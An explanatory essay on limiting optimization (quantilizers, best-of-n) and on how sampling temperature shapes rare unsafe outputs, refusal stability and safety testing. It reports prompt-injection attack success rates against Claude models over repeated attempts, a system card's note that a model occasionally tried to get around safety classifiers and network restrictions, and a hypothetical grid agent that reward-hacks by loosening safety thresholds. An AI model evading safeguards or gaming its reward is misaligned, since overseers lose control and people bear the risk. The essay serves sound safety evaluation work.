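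### Best-of-n sampling

A developer can get a similar effect without further training by drawing n answers from the reference model and returning the one with the highest reward. The chance that any of the n answers is disastrous is at most n times the chance for one answer. Best-of-100 sampling therefore has the same limit as a quantilizer with q = 0.01, and both raise a one-in-a-million chance of disaster to at most one in 10,000. The quantilizer's answers rank slightly higher, at the 99.5th percentile on average, compared with the 99th for best-of-100. A developer could approximate the quantilizer by drawing 10,000 answers and picking at random from the best 100, but this requires 100 times as many answers as best-of-100.

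Applied to the three answers A, B and C, the methods compare as follows.

| Method | Chance of answer C | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 2% | 0.74 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 4% | 0.88 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 20% | 0.80 |
| Penalized optimum, β = 0.03 | 7% | 0.86 |
| Penalized optimum, β = 0.002 | more than 99% | 0.40 |
| Best of 4 | 8% | 0.84 |
| Best of 100 | 87% | 0.47 |
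| Highest reward | 100% | 0.40 |

Every method helps at first and does harm when pushed too far. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove that under fairly general conditions the average true reward changes direction at most once as n, the number of answers drawn, grows, so a developer who finds a peak can stop there. They also tested a soft version, which draws n answers and picks one at random with softmax odds based on reward. In an experiment where the reward was wrong only for the top-scoring 5 percent of 60,000 answers, a well-tuned soft version beat ordinary best-of-n by about 10 percent once n reached roughly 50. Tuning requires some answers with known true rewards, which developers may be able to get from a slower, more accurate judge.

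Without such tuning, drawing more answers is risky. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that the worst-case shortfall from the best policy grows at least in proportion to the reward model's error times the square root of the number of answers. Going from 100 answers to 10,000 can therefore make this shortfall ten times as large.

The evidence for the training penalty is mixed. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that the penalty did not measurably increase true reward at a given distance from the reference model, so it helped no more than stopping training at that distance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in true reward with methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

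Correcting the reward may work better than limiting the optimization. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trained a reward model to give low scores to unfamiliar answers, and a model that greedily maximized this reward resisted reward hacking without any penalty. Developers can also combine the two approaches. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) adjusts the reference model's temperature and the weights on an ensemble when choosing among answers. It reports less reward hacking on mathematics and questions about images, with no loss of alignment performance.

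Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, make a theoretical case for limiting optimization. They imagine a coding agent that runs the software for an energy grid and earns reward for preventing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and risks a catastrophic blackout. An agent acting at random would be unlikely to do this much damage, because changing the grid's software at all takes skill. Under their assumptions, a sufficiently capable agent that fully optimizes a fixed objective based on outcomes causes a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractical amount of information about what people want. They also prove that some KL-limited amount of optimization can do better than none, even when the objective contains very little of that information, but the proof doesn't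 show how to find the right amount.

### Where does a trusted distribution come from?

A quantilizer's safety depends on its base distribution. If the base distribution leads to disaster one time in 1,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could do so up to one time in ten. If the base rate is one in 100, the bound gives no protection. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in designing agents that are part of their environment, raises the questions of where trusted distributions would come from and how anyone would estimate their expected error. In the example with utilities spread from 0 to 1, a designer who sets q = 0.1 because she believes k is 0.005 guarantees only 0.45 if k is really 0.05, which is no more than copying the base distribution would guarantee.

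Human behaviour is an obvious choice of base distribution, but in practice the agent would have a learned imitation of it. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) argues that an imitator may leave some probability on actions no person would take because it is too uncertain to rule them out. An optimizer can then favour those actions while adding little KL divergence. The paper proposes a pessimistic imitator that gives such actions less probability and asks a person for help when it is unsure. This restores the guarantee, but the need for human oversight may never end.

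### Many decisions in a row

The limit on harm also weakens with repetition. If an agent's chance of disaster is limited to one in 10,000 per decision, the expected number of disasters over 10,000 decisions could be as high as one, compared with 0.01 under the base distribution.

Quantilizing each decision separately gives weaker protection when harm depends on a combination of decisions. For example, an agent might type eight digits into a control panel where one code opens a floodgate. Random typing would open it one time in 100 million. If the agent quantilizes each digit separately with q = 0.1, each correct digit can become ten times as likely, and the gate can then open every time.

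The agent can avoid this by quantilizing whole codes, which limits the chance to one in 10 million, but for long plans that leaves little room for improvement. With q = 0.01 and 1,000 decisions, the agent can multiply the probability of a whole plan by at most 100, an increase of less than half a percent per decision if spread evenly. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* offers a compromise, a quantilizer for multi-step problems that a computer can find in polynomial time. But it assumes that harms are independent, so it doesn't cover cases like the floodgate.

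### Pressure to maximize

A company competing with others has a reason to keep lowering q. If the value of actions under the base distribution follows a bell curve, the average action of a quantilizer with q = 0.1 is 1.8 standard deviations above the mean. The figure rises to 2.7 for q = 0.01 and 3.4 for q = 0.001. The company sees each improvement at once, but the limit on disaster risk becomes ten times looser at each step, and this may not show up in any test. *Embedded Agency* describes q as a knob that seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly suddenly.

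The gains shrink with each step, so a company that accounted for the risk would have a reason to stop. But it may not count that risk in full if others would bear most of the harm. The next step would also be more tempting if the values had heavier tails than a bell curve, as in a search for a rare but very effective drug.

The agent itself might hand its task to a maximizer, since that is an effective way to get a good result. MIRI replies that a quantilizer will avoid this if it is very unlikely under the base distribution. For example, if a person would do it one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would do it at most one time in 10,000. This reply is weaker if the base distribution comes from engineers who build and run optimizers every day.

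## Sampling temperature and the rate of unsafe outputs

A language model that samples makes a random draw at every token, so even a very small chance of an unsafe draw adds up over a long reply. If each token in a 300-token reply has a 0.1 percent chance of starting unsafe content, the chance that the whole reply is safe is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74 percent. If the chance per token is 1 percent, only about 5 percent of replies are safe.

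Temperature strongly affects these small chances. Suppose a model is about to respond to a harmful request, and the first token of a refusal scores 7 points higher than the first token of a helpful answer. If these are the only two options, the model starts to help one time in 1,100 at temperature 1, one time in 34 at temperature 2, and one time in 1.2 million at temperature 0.5.

The first few tokens matter most because the model continues from what it has already written. "I'm sorry" usually leads to a refusal and "Sure" to an answer. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) examined 91 harmful requests that the model Qwen2.5-7B refused under greedy decoding, and found that 87 of the refusals began with "I'm sorry, but I". The paper also cites earlier work which found that safety training mainly shapes a model's first few tokens, so the training does less to prevent unsafe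 content once a reply has begun without a refusal.

An unusual opening doesn't always lead to an unsafe reply. At temperature 2, 43 percent of Qwen's samples departed from the greedy refusal within four tokens, and about half of those matched no known refusal opening. Yet about 93 percent of its samples on that set of requests were refusals.

### Many tries at the same prompt

If a prompt produces an unsafe reply with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one unsafe reply in n tries is

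1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 0.001, the chance of at least one unsafe output is about 1 percent after 10 tries, 10 percent after 100, 63 percent after 1,000 and over 99 percent after 5,000. Someone who keeps asking is therefore almost certain to see a failure that most users never will.

In published tests, the success rate of repeated attacks rises more slowly than this formula predicts. The best figures are for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 by the security firm Gray Swan. Strong attacks succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten, and 63 percent with 100. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the rates would have been 38 percent after ten attempts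 and 99 percent after 100.

The likely reason is that some attacks work quickly while others almost never do. For a given average success rate on the first try, such differences always lower the chance that at least one of many tries succeeds. Assuming that every attack has the average success rate therefore overstates the risk from retries, but the rate for a single attempt still greatly understates it.

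System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, gave similar figures in 2026. According to VentureBeat, the February card for Claude Opus 4.6 put the attack success rate against a model operating a graphical interface at 17.8 percent after one attempt and 78.6 percent after 200. Extra safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1 percent. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed even without safeguards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports much lower rates for later models. In another Gray Swan test, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 5.5 percent of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.0 percent against Opus 5. These tests varied the number of attempts, not the temperature, but they show that a safety figure means little unless the number of attempts is reported with it.

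Ordinary use also gives a model many chances to produce a rare unsafe output. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 reports that monitoring of the model inside the company caught occasional attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately. These occurred in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions. A rate just under that limit would still mean almost 100 cases per million completions.

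### What greedy decoding changes

Under greedy decoding, the same prompt should always get the same reply, so a given prompt produces an unsafe reply either every time or never. An unsafe reply that would appear once in 1,000 samples disappears for most prompts, because it isn't the model's most likely reply. But if the most likely reply is unsafe, everyone who sends that prompt gets it.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five open models. Each model answered every request once with greedy decoding and 10,000 times at temperature 1. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful reply.

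| Model | Greedy, one reply | Temperature 1, 10,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another AI model judged the replies, and its mistakes could inflate the last column. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe reply in 10,000, it would flag at least one safe reply for 63 percent of requests. Olmo's much lower figure suggests that the judge made this mistake less often, at least on Olmo's replies.

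The comparison also gives sampling 10,000 chances to fail and greedy decoding only one, so it doesn't show that a sampled reply is more dangerous on average. For example, out of 1,000 harmful prompts, ten might always fail under greedy decoding and the other 990 never. With sampling, those ten might fail 60 percent of the time and the rest 0.1 percent.

| Situation | Greedy decoding | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
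| One request with a random prompt | 1% chance of failure | 0.7% chance of failure |
| 1,000 tries at the same random prompt | 1% chance of any failure | 64% chance of any failure |
| One try at a prompt that fails under greedy decoding | certain failure | 60% chance of failure |
| A million requests, spread evenly over the prompts | 10,000 failures | about 7,000 failures |

For a single careless user, the relevant measure is the average failure rate, which in this case is slightly lower with sampling. If fewer prompts always failed, greedy decoding would have the lower rate. Developers have to measure both rates for their own model.

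Greedy decoding is much safer than sampling against a user who keeps repeating one prompt, because she gets the same reply each time. This protection is limited, since rewording the prompt can change the reply. Angell and colleagues had an AI model paraphrase the requests, without trying to make them more effective, and found that this could change the chance of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. Once someone finds a wording that produces a harmful reply under greedy decoding, she can share it, and it will work for everyone. Limiting the number of attempts helps at any temperature.

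Over millions of ordinary requests, the average rate matters again, and so does the way failures are spread across prompts. In the example, greedy decoding produces all 10,000 failures on ten prompts. A developer can find them by testing each prompt once, reproduce them, and try to fix them. With sampling, about 1,000 of the failures are scattered over 990 prompts, and testing each of those once would probably reveal only one failure. Greedy decoding is the better choice if a single failure would be disastrous and the developer can list every prompt in advance, but a public chatbot gets far too many different prompts to list.

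### Measured effects on refusals

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026; first released in December 2025) tested how consistently four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters refused 876 harmful requests. Each model responded to every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. An AI judge sorted the 70,080 replies into refusals, partial answers and full compliance.

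At temperature 0, the five replies to a request did not all get the same label for 7.8 percent of requests on average. That share rose to 13.9 percent at temperature 0.3, 16.8 percent at 0.7 and 19.4 percent at 1. Requests for copyrighted text were the least stable category, and requests about self-harm were the most stable.

The results at temperature 0 also show that greedy decoding isn't perfectly deterministic. Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical replies to only 73.4 percent of requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B to 17.6 percent. Larsen thinks the likely cause is tiny rounding differences when a graphics processor handles many requests together. A borderline prompt can therefore still occasionally get an unsafe reply at temperature 0.

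Howard and colleagues tested seven models on 2,650 prompts, about half of which a model should refuse. For each model, they took the prompts it refused under greedy decoding and sampled ten replies to each prompt at higher temperatures. At temperature 2, an average of 91.9 percent of the replies were still coherent refusals. For four of the models, the next table gives the share of these prompts that received at least one coherent non-refusal among the ten replies.

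| Model | Temperature 1 | Temperature 1.5 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 5.9% | 15.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 6.8% | 10.1% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.2% | 18.6% | 28.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 16.9% | 25.8% | 38.2% |

Howard and colleagues' remedy uses greedy decoding to decide whether to refuse and sampling for all other replies. Their system first generates a few tokens greedily. If these match the start of a known refusal, it completes the reply greedily and returns it. Otherwise it discards them and samples from the beginning at the chosen temperature. At temperature 2, this raised the share of refusals preserved from 91.9 to 98.3 percent and added only 2 to 4 percent to the typical response time for other prompts. The method can't help where the greedy reply is unsafe, and it also preserves refusals of harmless requests.

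### Why the average effect can be small

These results don't mean that a higher temperature always makes a model less safe. In Larsen's study, full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0 percent of replies. Larsen suggests that some replies at that temperature may have counted as safe only because they were less coherent. Temperature also had a small effect on consistency (Kendall's W was 0.038 on a scale from 0 to 1). On average, 97.7 percent of a request's replies agreed with the most common label at temperature 0, compared with 94.2 percent at temperature 1.

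Another reason is that raising the temperature can make a model either more or less likely to comply, depending on the prompt. With two options, doubling the temperature replaces the odds between them with their square root. If the odds are 1,000 to 1 in favour of refusing, they fall to about 32 to 1, so the model complies more often. If the same odds favour complying, the model refuses more often. The average compliance rate can therefore stay the same while responses to individual prompts become less predictable.

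Howard and colleagues' main measure can't show gains of the second kind, because it includes only prompts that the model refused under greedy decoding. On the largest of their three prompt sets, Llama correctly refused or answered 83.8 percent of the time at temperature 1, 84.3 percent at 1.5 and 82.4 percent at 2. For prompts that got a harmless answer under greedy decoding, only 0.7 to 1.4 percent of sampled replies at temperature 2 were harmful, depending on the model.

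Moderate temperatures therefore seem to have little effect on the average safety of these models. But the average is the wrong measure for a persistent user, who needs only one unsafe output.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A test with 1,000 queries can't directly show what will happen in 100,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, proposed a way to extrapolate. Instead of recording whether each query fails, they estimate its probability of failing. They then look at how this probability grows for the worst query as the number of queries rises. If pₙ is the failure probability that one query in n exceeds, their method assumes that

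−log pₙ = C × n⁻ᵏ

for large n, where C and k are constants that they fit to the ten riskiest queries in the test.

Suppose the riskiest query in 100 fails one time in 100 million, and the riskiest in 1,000 fails one time in 10,000. The number of zeros in the odds has halved, from eight to four. If the pattern continues, a developer who has never seen a failure could forecast that the riskiest query in 10,000 will fail one time in 100, and the riskiest in 100,000 one time in ten.

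To measure such tiny probabilities, Jones and colleagues mostly calculated how likely the model was to give one specific harmful answer, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. This is fast, but it misses answers that give the same information in different words. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that later queries come from the same source as the test queries, so it may fail if users change their behaviour to get around the model's refusals.

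Angell and colleagues make harmful replies more common during the test and then correct for this. They alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, sample from it, and weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. For example, if a reply has a probability of 0.0001 under the original model and 0.2 under the unsafe version, each occurrence counts as 0.0005 of a failure. In 500 samples it would appear about 100 times, which adds up to 0.05 failures and gives the correct rate of 0.05/500 = 0.0001. The same number of samples from the original model would probably have produced no failures. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing, but it requires access to the model's weights.

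Some failures are rare because few prompts cause them. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, searched for such prompts in stages. They kept the prompts with the worst results, generated similar ones, and repeated the process. If each of three stages keeps the worst tenth, and a fifth of the final prompts exceed the failure threshold, the estimated rate is 0.1³ × 0.2, or one in 5,000. They used greedy decoding, so all the randomness came from the choice of prompts. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations. They tested it only on overlong and repetitive replies. Their prompts were also artificial, so the rates don't predict how often real users will see these failures.

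Real conversations give better estimates for more common failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes removing the last reply from past conversations and having a new model write a replacement. OpenAI used about 1.3 million conversations to predict how often several of its models would misbehave after release. The typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, though the worst errors were much larger. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure failures rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

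### How many samples does a safety test need?

If n independent replies are all safe, the true failure rate could still be above zero. To be 95 percent confident that it is below p, a tester needs

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

which gives n of about 3/p for small p.

| Safe replies with no failures | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
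| 3 million | one in a million |

If one of 3,000 replies is unsafe, the limit rises from 0.1 to about 0.16 percent. The same rule applies to the perfect scores in system cards. Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder, but that result is consistent with an attack success rate of up to 2.3 percent in similar scenarios.

Larsen recommends much smaller samples, such as three replies per prompt at low temperatures, but for a different purpose. Three replies are usually enough to find out what a model most often does with a prompt. We can learn very little about rare failures from them, because even if all three are safe, the failure rate could be as high as 63 percent.

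How a tester should allocate samples depends on the threat. For ordinary traffic, she can draw 3,000 different prompts from real use and sample one reply to each. If all the replies are safe, the average failure rate is probably below 0.1 percent, although a few prompts could still fail every time. To establish the same limit for each of 1,000 prompts, she would need 3,000 replies to each, or 3 million in all.

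The requirement is stricter when a user can retry a prompt. If he can try it 100 times and the developer wants at most a 1 percent chance of any failure, the failure rate per try must be no more than about one in 10,000. Showing this takes about 30,000 safe replies to a single prompt. With truly deterministic greedy decoding, one reply would be enough to test that prompt, but not any rewording of it. In either case, the test has to use the deployed system's temperature. A greedy test of Llama-3.1-8B would find harmful replies to 1.6 percent of Angell and colleagues' requests and miss most of the requests that can produce harmful replies at temperature 1.

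Larger samples can't make up for an unreliable judge. Larsen's judge gave different labels to 3.6 percent of pairs of identical replies from Qwen 2.5. A judge that noisy can't show that a failure rate is below 0.1 percent, so people would have to check the replies it flags and a sample of those it passes.

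## Is sampling temperature an alignment decision?

Here, choosing a setting counts as an alignment decision if it affects how often a model acts against what its developers or users want. A failure rate measured at one temperature holds only for that temperature, so it matters who can change the temperature.

### Who controls the temperature now

A few years ago, developers using a closed model through an API could usually choose the temperature. Google Cloud's *Experiment with parameter values* lists a range of 0 to 2 for Gemini 1.5 Flash, with a default of 1. That changed with GPT-5. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user who requested a temperature of 0.1 got an error message saying that the model supported only the default value of 1.

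The other large providers have since moved the same way. Anthropic rejects any request that sets a non-default temperature on Claude Opus 4.7 or a later Opus model, and recommends guiding the model with prompts instead. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave the setting out. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells them to remove it unless they have turned off the model's reasoning, which isn't possible with GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Google ignores the setting from Gemini 3.6 Flash onward and plans to return an error in future generations if a request includes it.

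Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it at any temperature. For Qwen3, a Chinese model family released in 2025, the developers recommend a temperature of 0.6 in reasoning mode and 0.7 otherwise. They warn against greedy decoding in reasoning mode because it can cause endless repetition.

| Model | Can the user change the temperature? | Developer's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | no, the request fails | use prompts |
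| GPT-6 Astra | no | remove the setting |
| GPT-6 Luna | only with reasoning off | remove it when reasoning is on |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | no, the value has no effect | write explicit rules in the system instruction |
| Qwen3 | yes | 0.6 or 0.7, and no greedy decoding when reasoning |

A fixed temperature makes safety tests easier to interpret, since the tester and the public use the same setting. It also stops an attacker from raising the temperature to make refusals less reliable.

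Silently ignoring the setting is riskier than rejecting it, because a developer might request temperature zero from Gemini 3.6 Flash, get no error, and report the results as greedy decoding. The same can happen through an intermediary. OpenRouter ignores the temperature setting for Claude Sonnet 5, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, although Anthropic's own API rejects non-default values.

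OpenAI also tells developers to stop requesting token probabilities when reasoning is on. Jones and colleagues used such probabilities to calculate how likely a particular harmful answer is. Without them, an outside tester has to draw many replies to estimate this.

### Watermarks and the choice of words

Providers have recently gained a legal reason to control sampling. Anthropic explains in *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) that it adopted a watermark to comply with the EU AI Act. When several next words would do equally well, a secret key and the preceding few words determine the choice instead of an ordinary random-number generator. Someone with the key can later check whether a text fits the pattern. The method comes from Google DeepMind, which found no significant difference in users' ratings when it served watermarked replies to some Gemini traffic.

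The watermark works only where the model can pick from more than one word. It cannot mark places where only one word is right, and it could not mark any text produced by truly greedy decoding. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists six older models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, whose text may not reliably carry the watermark at a non-default temperature.

Changing the source of the randomness in this way is meant to leave each word's probability unchanged, whereas changing the temperature alters those probabilities and therefore the policy the developer trained.

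### Deploying a policy that nobody trained

Let π_T(y) be the probability of answer y at temperature T, and r(y) its reward. If the developer samples at temperature 1 during reinforcement learning, training raises the average reward

Σ_y π₁(y) r(y)

A deployer who chooses another temperature gets the average under π_T, which training never measured. It may be higher or lower.

Suppose that each time an agent's web request fails, at temperature 1 it retries the same request with probability 0.8 and looks for another route with probability 0.2. It takes five decisions on average to look for another route, so the habit reduces reward only slightly and training may not remove it. The chance that the agent is still retrying after 20 decisions is 1 percent at temperature 1, 30 percent at temperature 0.5, and 100 percent under greedy decoding. Random sampling compensated for the agent's most likely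 action being a bad one, much as it does for an agent without memory.

Greedy text can also differ from anything the model wrote in training. If a model gives its second choice a 10 percent chance at each of 1,000 tokens, a sampled reply contains about 100 second choices. A greedy reply contains none, which would happen under sampling with probability 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶. As a greedy reply grows, the model therefore has to continue a kind of text that it almost never had to continue during training.

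This fits what providers report. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide*, which covers models that still accepted the setting, strongly recommends a temperature of 1 because Google optimized the models' reasoning for it. It warns that lower values may cause looping or worse results on complex mathematics. These warnings are good evidence that a mismatch can harm performance but weak evidence about alignment, because a looping model is failing at its task, usually without pursuing a harmful one.

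Some tasks also clearly benefit from a lower temperature. In the GPT-5 thread, a developer argues for keeping the setting because classification should return the top answer, not a random alternative. Suppose a model sorts messages into two groups. For each message, it gives one label a 90 percent probability, and that label is correct 90 percent of the time. Greedy decoding always picks that label, so it is right 90 percent of the time. Sampling at temperature 1 is right only 82 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The messages don't depend on how the model chooses, so the proof against coin flips applies.

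### Which views users see

Temperature also affects the mix of answers that many users receive. Suppose a contested question has three reasonable answers, and a model opens with them 50, 30 and 20 percent of the time at temperature 1. Under greedy decoding, a million users would all get the most common answer. About 66 percent would get it at temperature 0.5, and about 42 percent at temperature 2.

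A provider that serves many people thus influences which views are common, even if no single reply is objectionable. The effect is larger because copies of a model already make the same choices far more often than people do.

Sampling is a poor remedy, though. Each user still sees only one answer and doesn't know that others got different ones. If post-training has narrowed the three answers' probabilities to 98, 1.5 and 0.5 percent, even temperature 2 gives 84 percent of users the first answer. A model informs every user better by describing all three views in one reply, which it can do even under greedy decoding. Whether it does depends on its training and prompt.

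### Why temperature zero still varies

In Larsen's tests, replies to the same prompt varied even under greedy decoding. Anthropic notes that temperature zero never guaranteed identical outputs on its earlier models. Google Cloud described Gemini 1.5 as mostly deterministic at temperature zero.

The variation starts with rounding. A computer stores a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it there. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

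*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, traces the change in the order of addition between runs to how servers batch requests. Servers process several users' requests together, and the software adds numbers in a different order depending on the batch's size. If you send the same prompt twice, the second may share the server with more requests, and rounding then makes the model's scores differ very slightly. When two tokens are almost tied, that difference is enough to swap them, and the rest of the reply follows from a different word.

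Horace He and colleagues asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

They then rewrote the key calculations to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 replies were identical. The change made the software slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version and 42 seconds with an improved one, which is about 62 percent longer than the standard software took. Later that month the developers of SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, built on this work and reported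 an average slowdown of about 34 percent.

Repeatable arithmetic also matters in training. Developers often use one program to sample answers and another to update the model, and the two compute slightly different probabilities because they round differently. The update then treats answers from one policy as if they came from another. In He and colleagues' experiment, the reward collapsed partway through training when they didn't correct for this mismatch. Training ran smoothly without a correction once they made both programs compute exactly the same probabilities.

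With these fixes, repeatable output doesn't require greedy decoding. SGLang's developers extended their fix to sampling at higher temperatures, where a saved seed reproduces the draws. A provider can therefore give users varied replies and still reproduce any one of them, as long as it keeps the seed and the exact model, software and input.

### Replaying incidents and rehearsing attacks

Suppose an agent deletes a customer's files and an investigator wants to know why. A complete log shows what the agent did, but she needs to run the agent again to test a possible cause, such as a suspicious email it had read.

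An exact replay confirms that she has reconstructed the conditions, but it is only one run. To learn whether the email made deletion more likely, she has to compare rates. If the agent deletes the files in 3 of 200 sampled runs with the email and in none of 200 without it, the evidence is weak, because all three deletions would fall in the first group about one time in eight even if the email had no effect. Greedy decoding would give her one clear result with the email and one without it. But the result with the email might change if the email were worded slightly differently, so she would have to test different wordings instead of sampling repeatedly.

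Predictability helps attackers too. Someone who can use the same model from his own account can rehearse an attack before trying it on a target. Suppose a failed attempt raises an alarm, so he gets only one real try. If the deployed agent decodes greedily and he can copy its input exactly, an attack that worked in rehearsal will work again. If the agent samples, an attack that works 60 percent of the time has a 40 percent chance of being discovered.

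This protection is limited because the attacker can keep rehearsing until he finds a wording that works 99 percent of the time, and sampling then hardly helps the defender. He also rarely knows the target's whole input, such as its private instructions and earlier messages, which makes rehearsal less reliable at any temperature. Defenders therefore still need to make the attack fail, even if they hide the random draws. A provider that saves seeds for audits should still keep them secret.

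### The case that temperature is a minor setting

Temperature only rescales preferences that are already in the model's weights. It never changes the ranking of the tokens at any single step, so it can't make a model stop preferring a harmful action. And if the right action leads by a wide enough margin, sampling at temperature 1 almost never picks a wrong one.

Temperature can, however, change the order of whole replies. Suppose a model starts with "Yes" 60 percent of the time and then picks evenly among ten endings. The other 40 percent of the time, it starts with "No" and always ends the same way. The "No" reply is the most likely complete reply, at 40 percent against 6 percent for each "Yes" reply, but greedy decoding never produces it because it picks "Yes" first. So temperature can do more than sharpen a model's overall preferences, although it works only with probabilities learned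 in training.

An agent's runs also vary because web pages change, searches return new results, and tools respond at different speeds. If each of 50 steps has a 2 percent chance of encountering a difference that matters, about 64 percent of runs will encounter at least one. Greedy decoding would remove the variation that comes from sampling, but not the variation from these other sources.

Training and safeguards usually make more difference than temperature. In Larsen's tests, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 only slightly reduced agreement among replies to the same request. At a fixed temperature of 1, the share of Angell and colleagues' requests that drew a harmful reply differed more than fivefold between models. The two studies measured different things, so the comparison is rough, but a developer trying to make a model safer would probably gain little by adjusting the temperature.

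The argument is weakest for rare failures. Halving the temperature turns odds of 1,000 to 1 against a harmful action into a million to 1, which hardly changes the average but matters to a service that handles a billion requests. The argument is also weak for agents like the one stuck on a failed web request, whose most likely action is wrong and whose second most likely action is right.

Temperature therefore meets the definition of an alignment decision, but mostly because it is part of the configuration that needs testing. No temperature corrects a model that prefers the wrong action, but a developer who changes the temperature should repeat the safety tests, just as they would after changing the system prompt.

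### Options for a deployer

The simplest option is to keep the provider's temperature setting. Google and Qwen's developers warn about low temperatures, and keeping the provider's setting means running the same policy that the provider trained and, usually, tested. On the newest closed models, it is the only option. Rare failures remain, so the deployer still has to limit retries and check dangerous actions.

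A prompt can make a model's choices less random, as a lower temperature does. If a clear rule raises the right action's lead over the alternative from 2 points to 7, the alternative's chance falls from 12 percent to 0.1 percent. Without the rule, the same result would require a temperature of about 0.29. A prompt can also change which action is most likely, which temperature can't. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash* suggests controlling determinism with the amount of reasoning and a response schema, which is a required format for the reply. A schema that permits only "approve" or "reject" rules out other answers, but the model can still vary between the two.

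A second option is to use a different temperature setting for high-stakes steps. The best direct evidence comes from Howard and colleagues, who used greedy decoding to determine whether the model refuses, then sampled the replies that weren't refusals. This preserved more refusals at high temperatures. The method requires control over decoding, so it suits open-weight models.

A deployer can get a similar effect on a closed model by running it several times. Suppose an agent wrongly proposes a payment 2 percent of the time and correctly proposes one 95 percent of the time when a payment is due. If an ordinary program pays only when three separate runs agree, and their errors are independent, wrong payments fall to 8 in a million and about 14 percent of correct payments go to a person for review. But the runs use the same model, so the same input can mislead all of them. If a forged invoice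 fools the model 90 percent of the time, all three runs will approve it 73 percent of the time.

The third option is to decode almost greedily and use a tool for randomness when a strategy needs it, as in scheduling patrols or spreading identical agents across servers. Foster's tests support using the tool, since models follow stated odds badly by themselves but fairly accurately with a random-number generator. The tests don't show that near-greedy decoding is the best setting for the rest of the work, and the warnings about looping are a reason to avoid it for a reasoning model. The variation left at temperature zero can't replace the tool, because nobody chose its odds and they depend on how busy the server is. In the Feynman test, that variation split the replies 992 to 8.

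The two parts of this option don't depend on each other, so a deployer who can't change the temperature can still have an ordinary program make the random draw.
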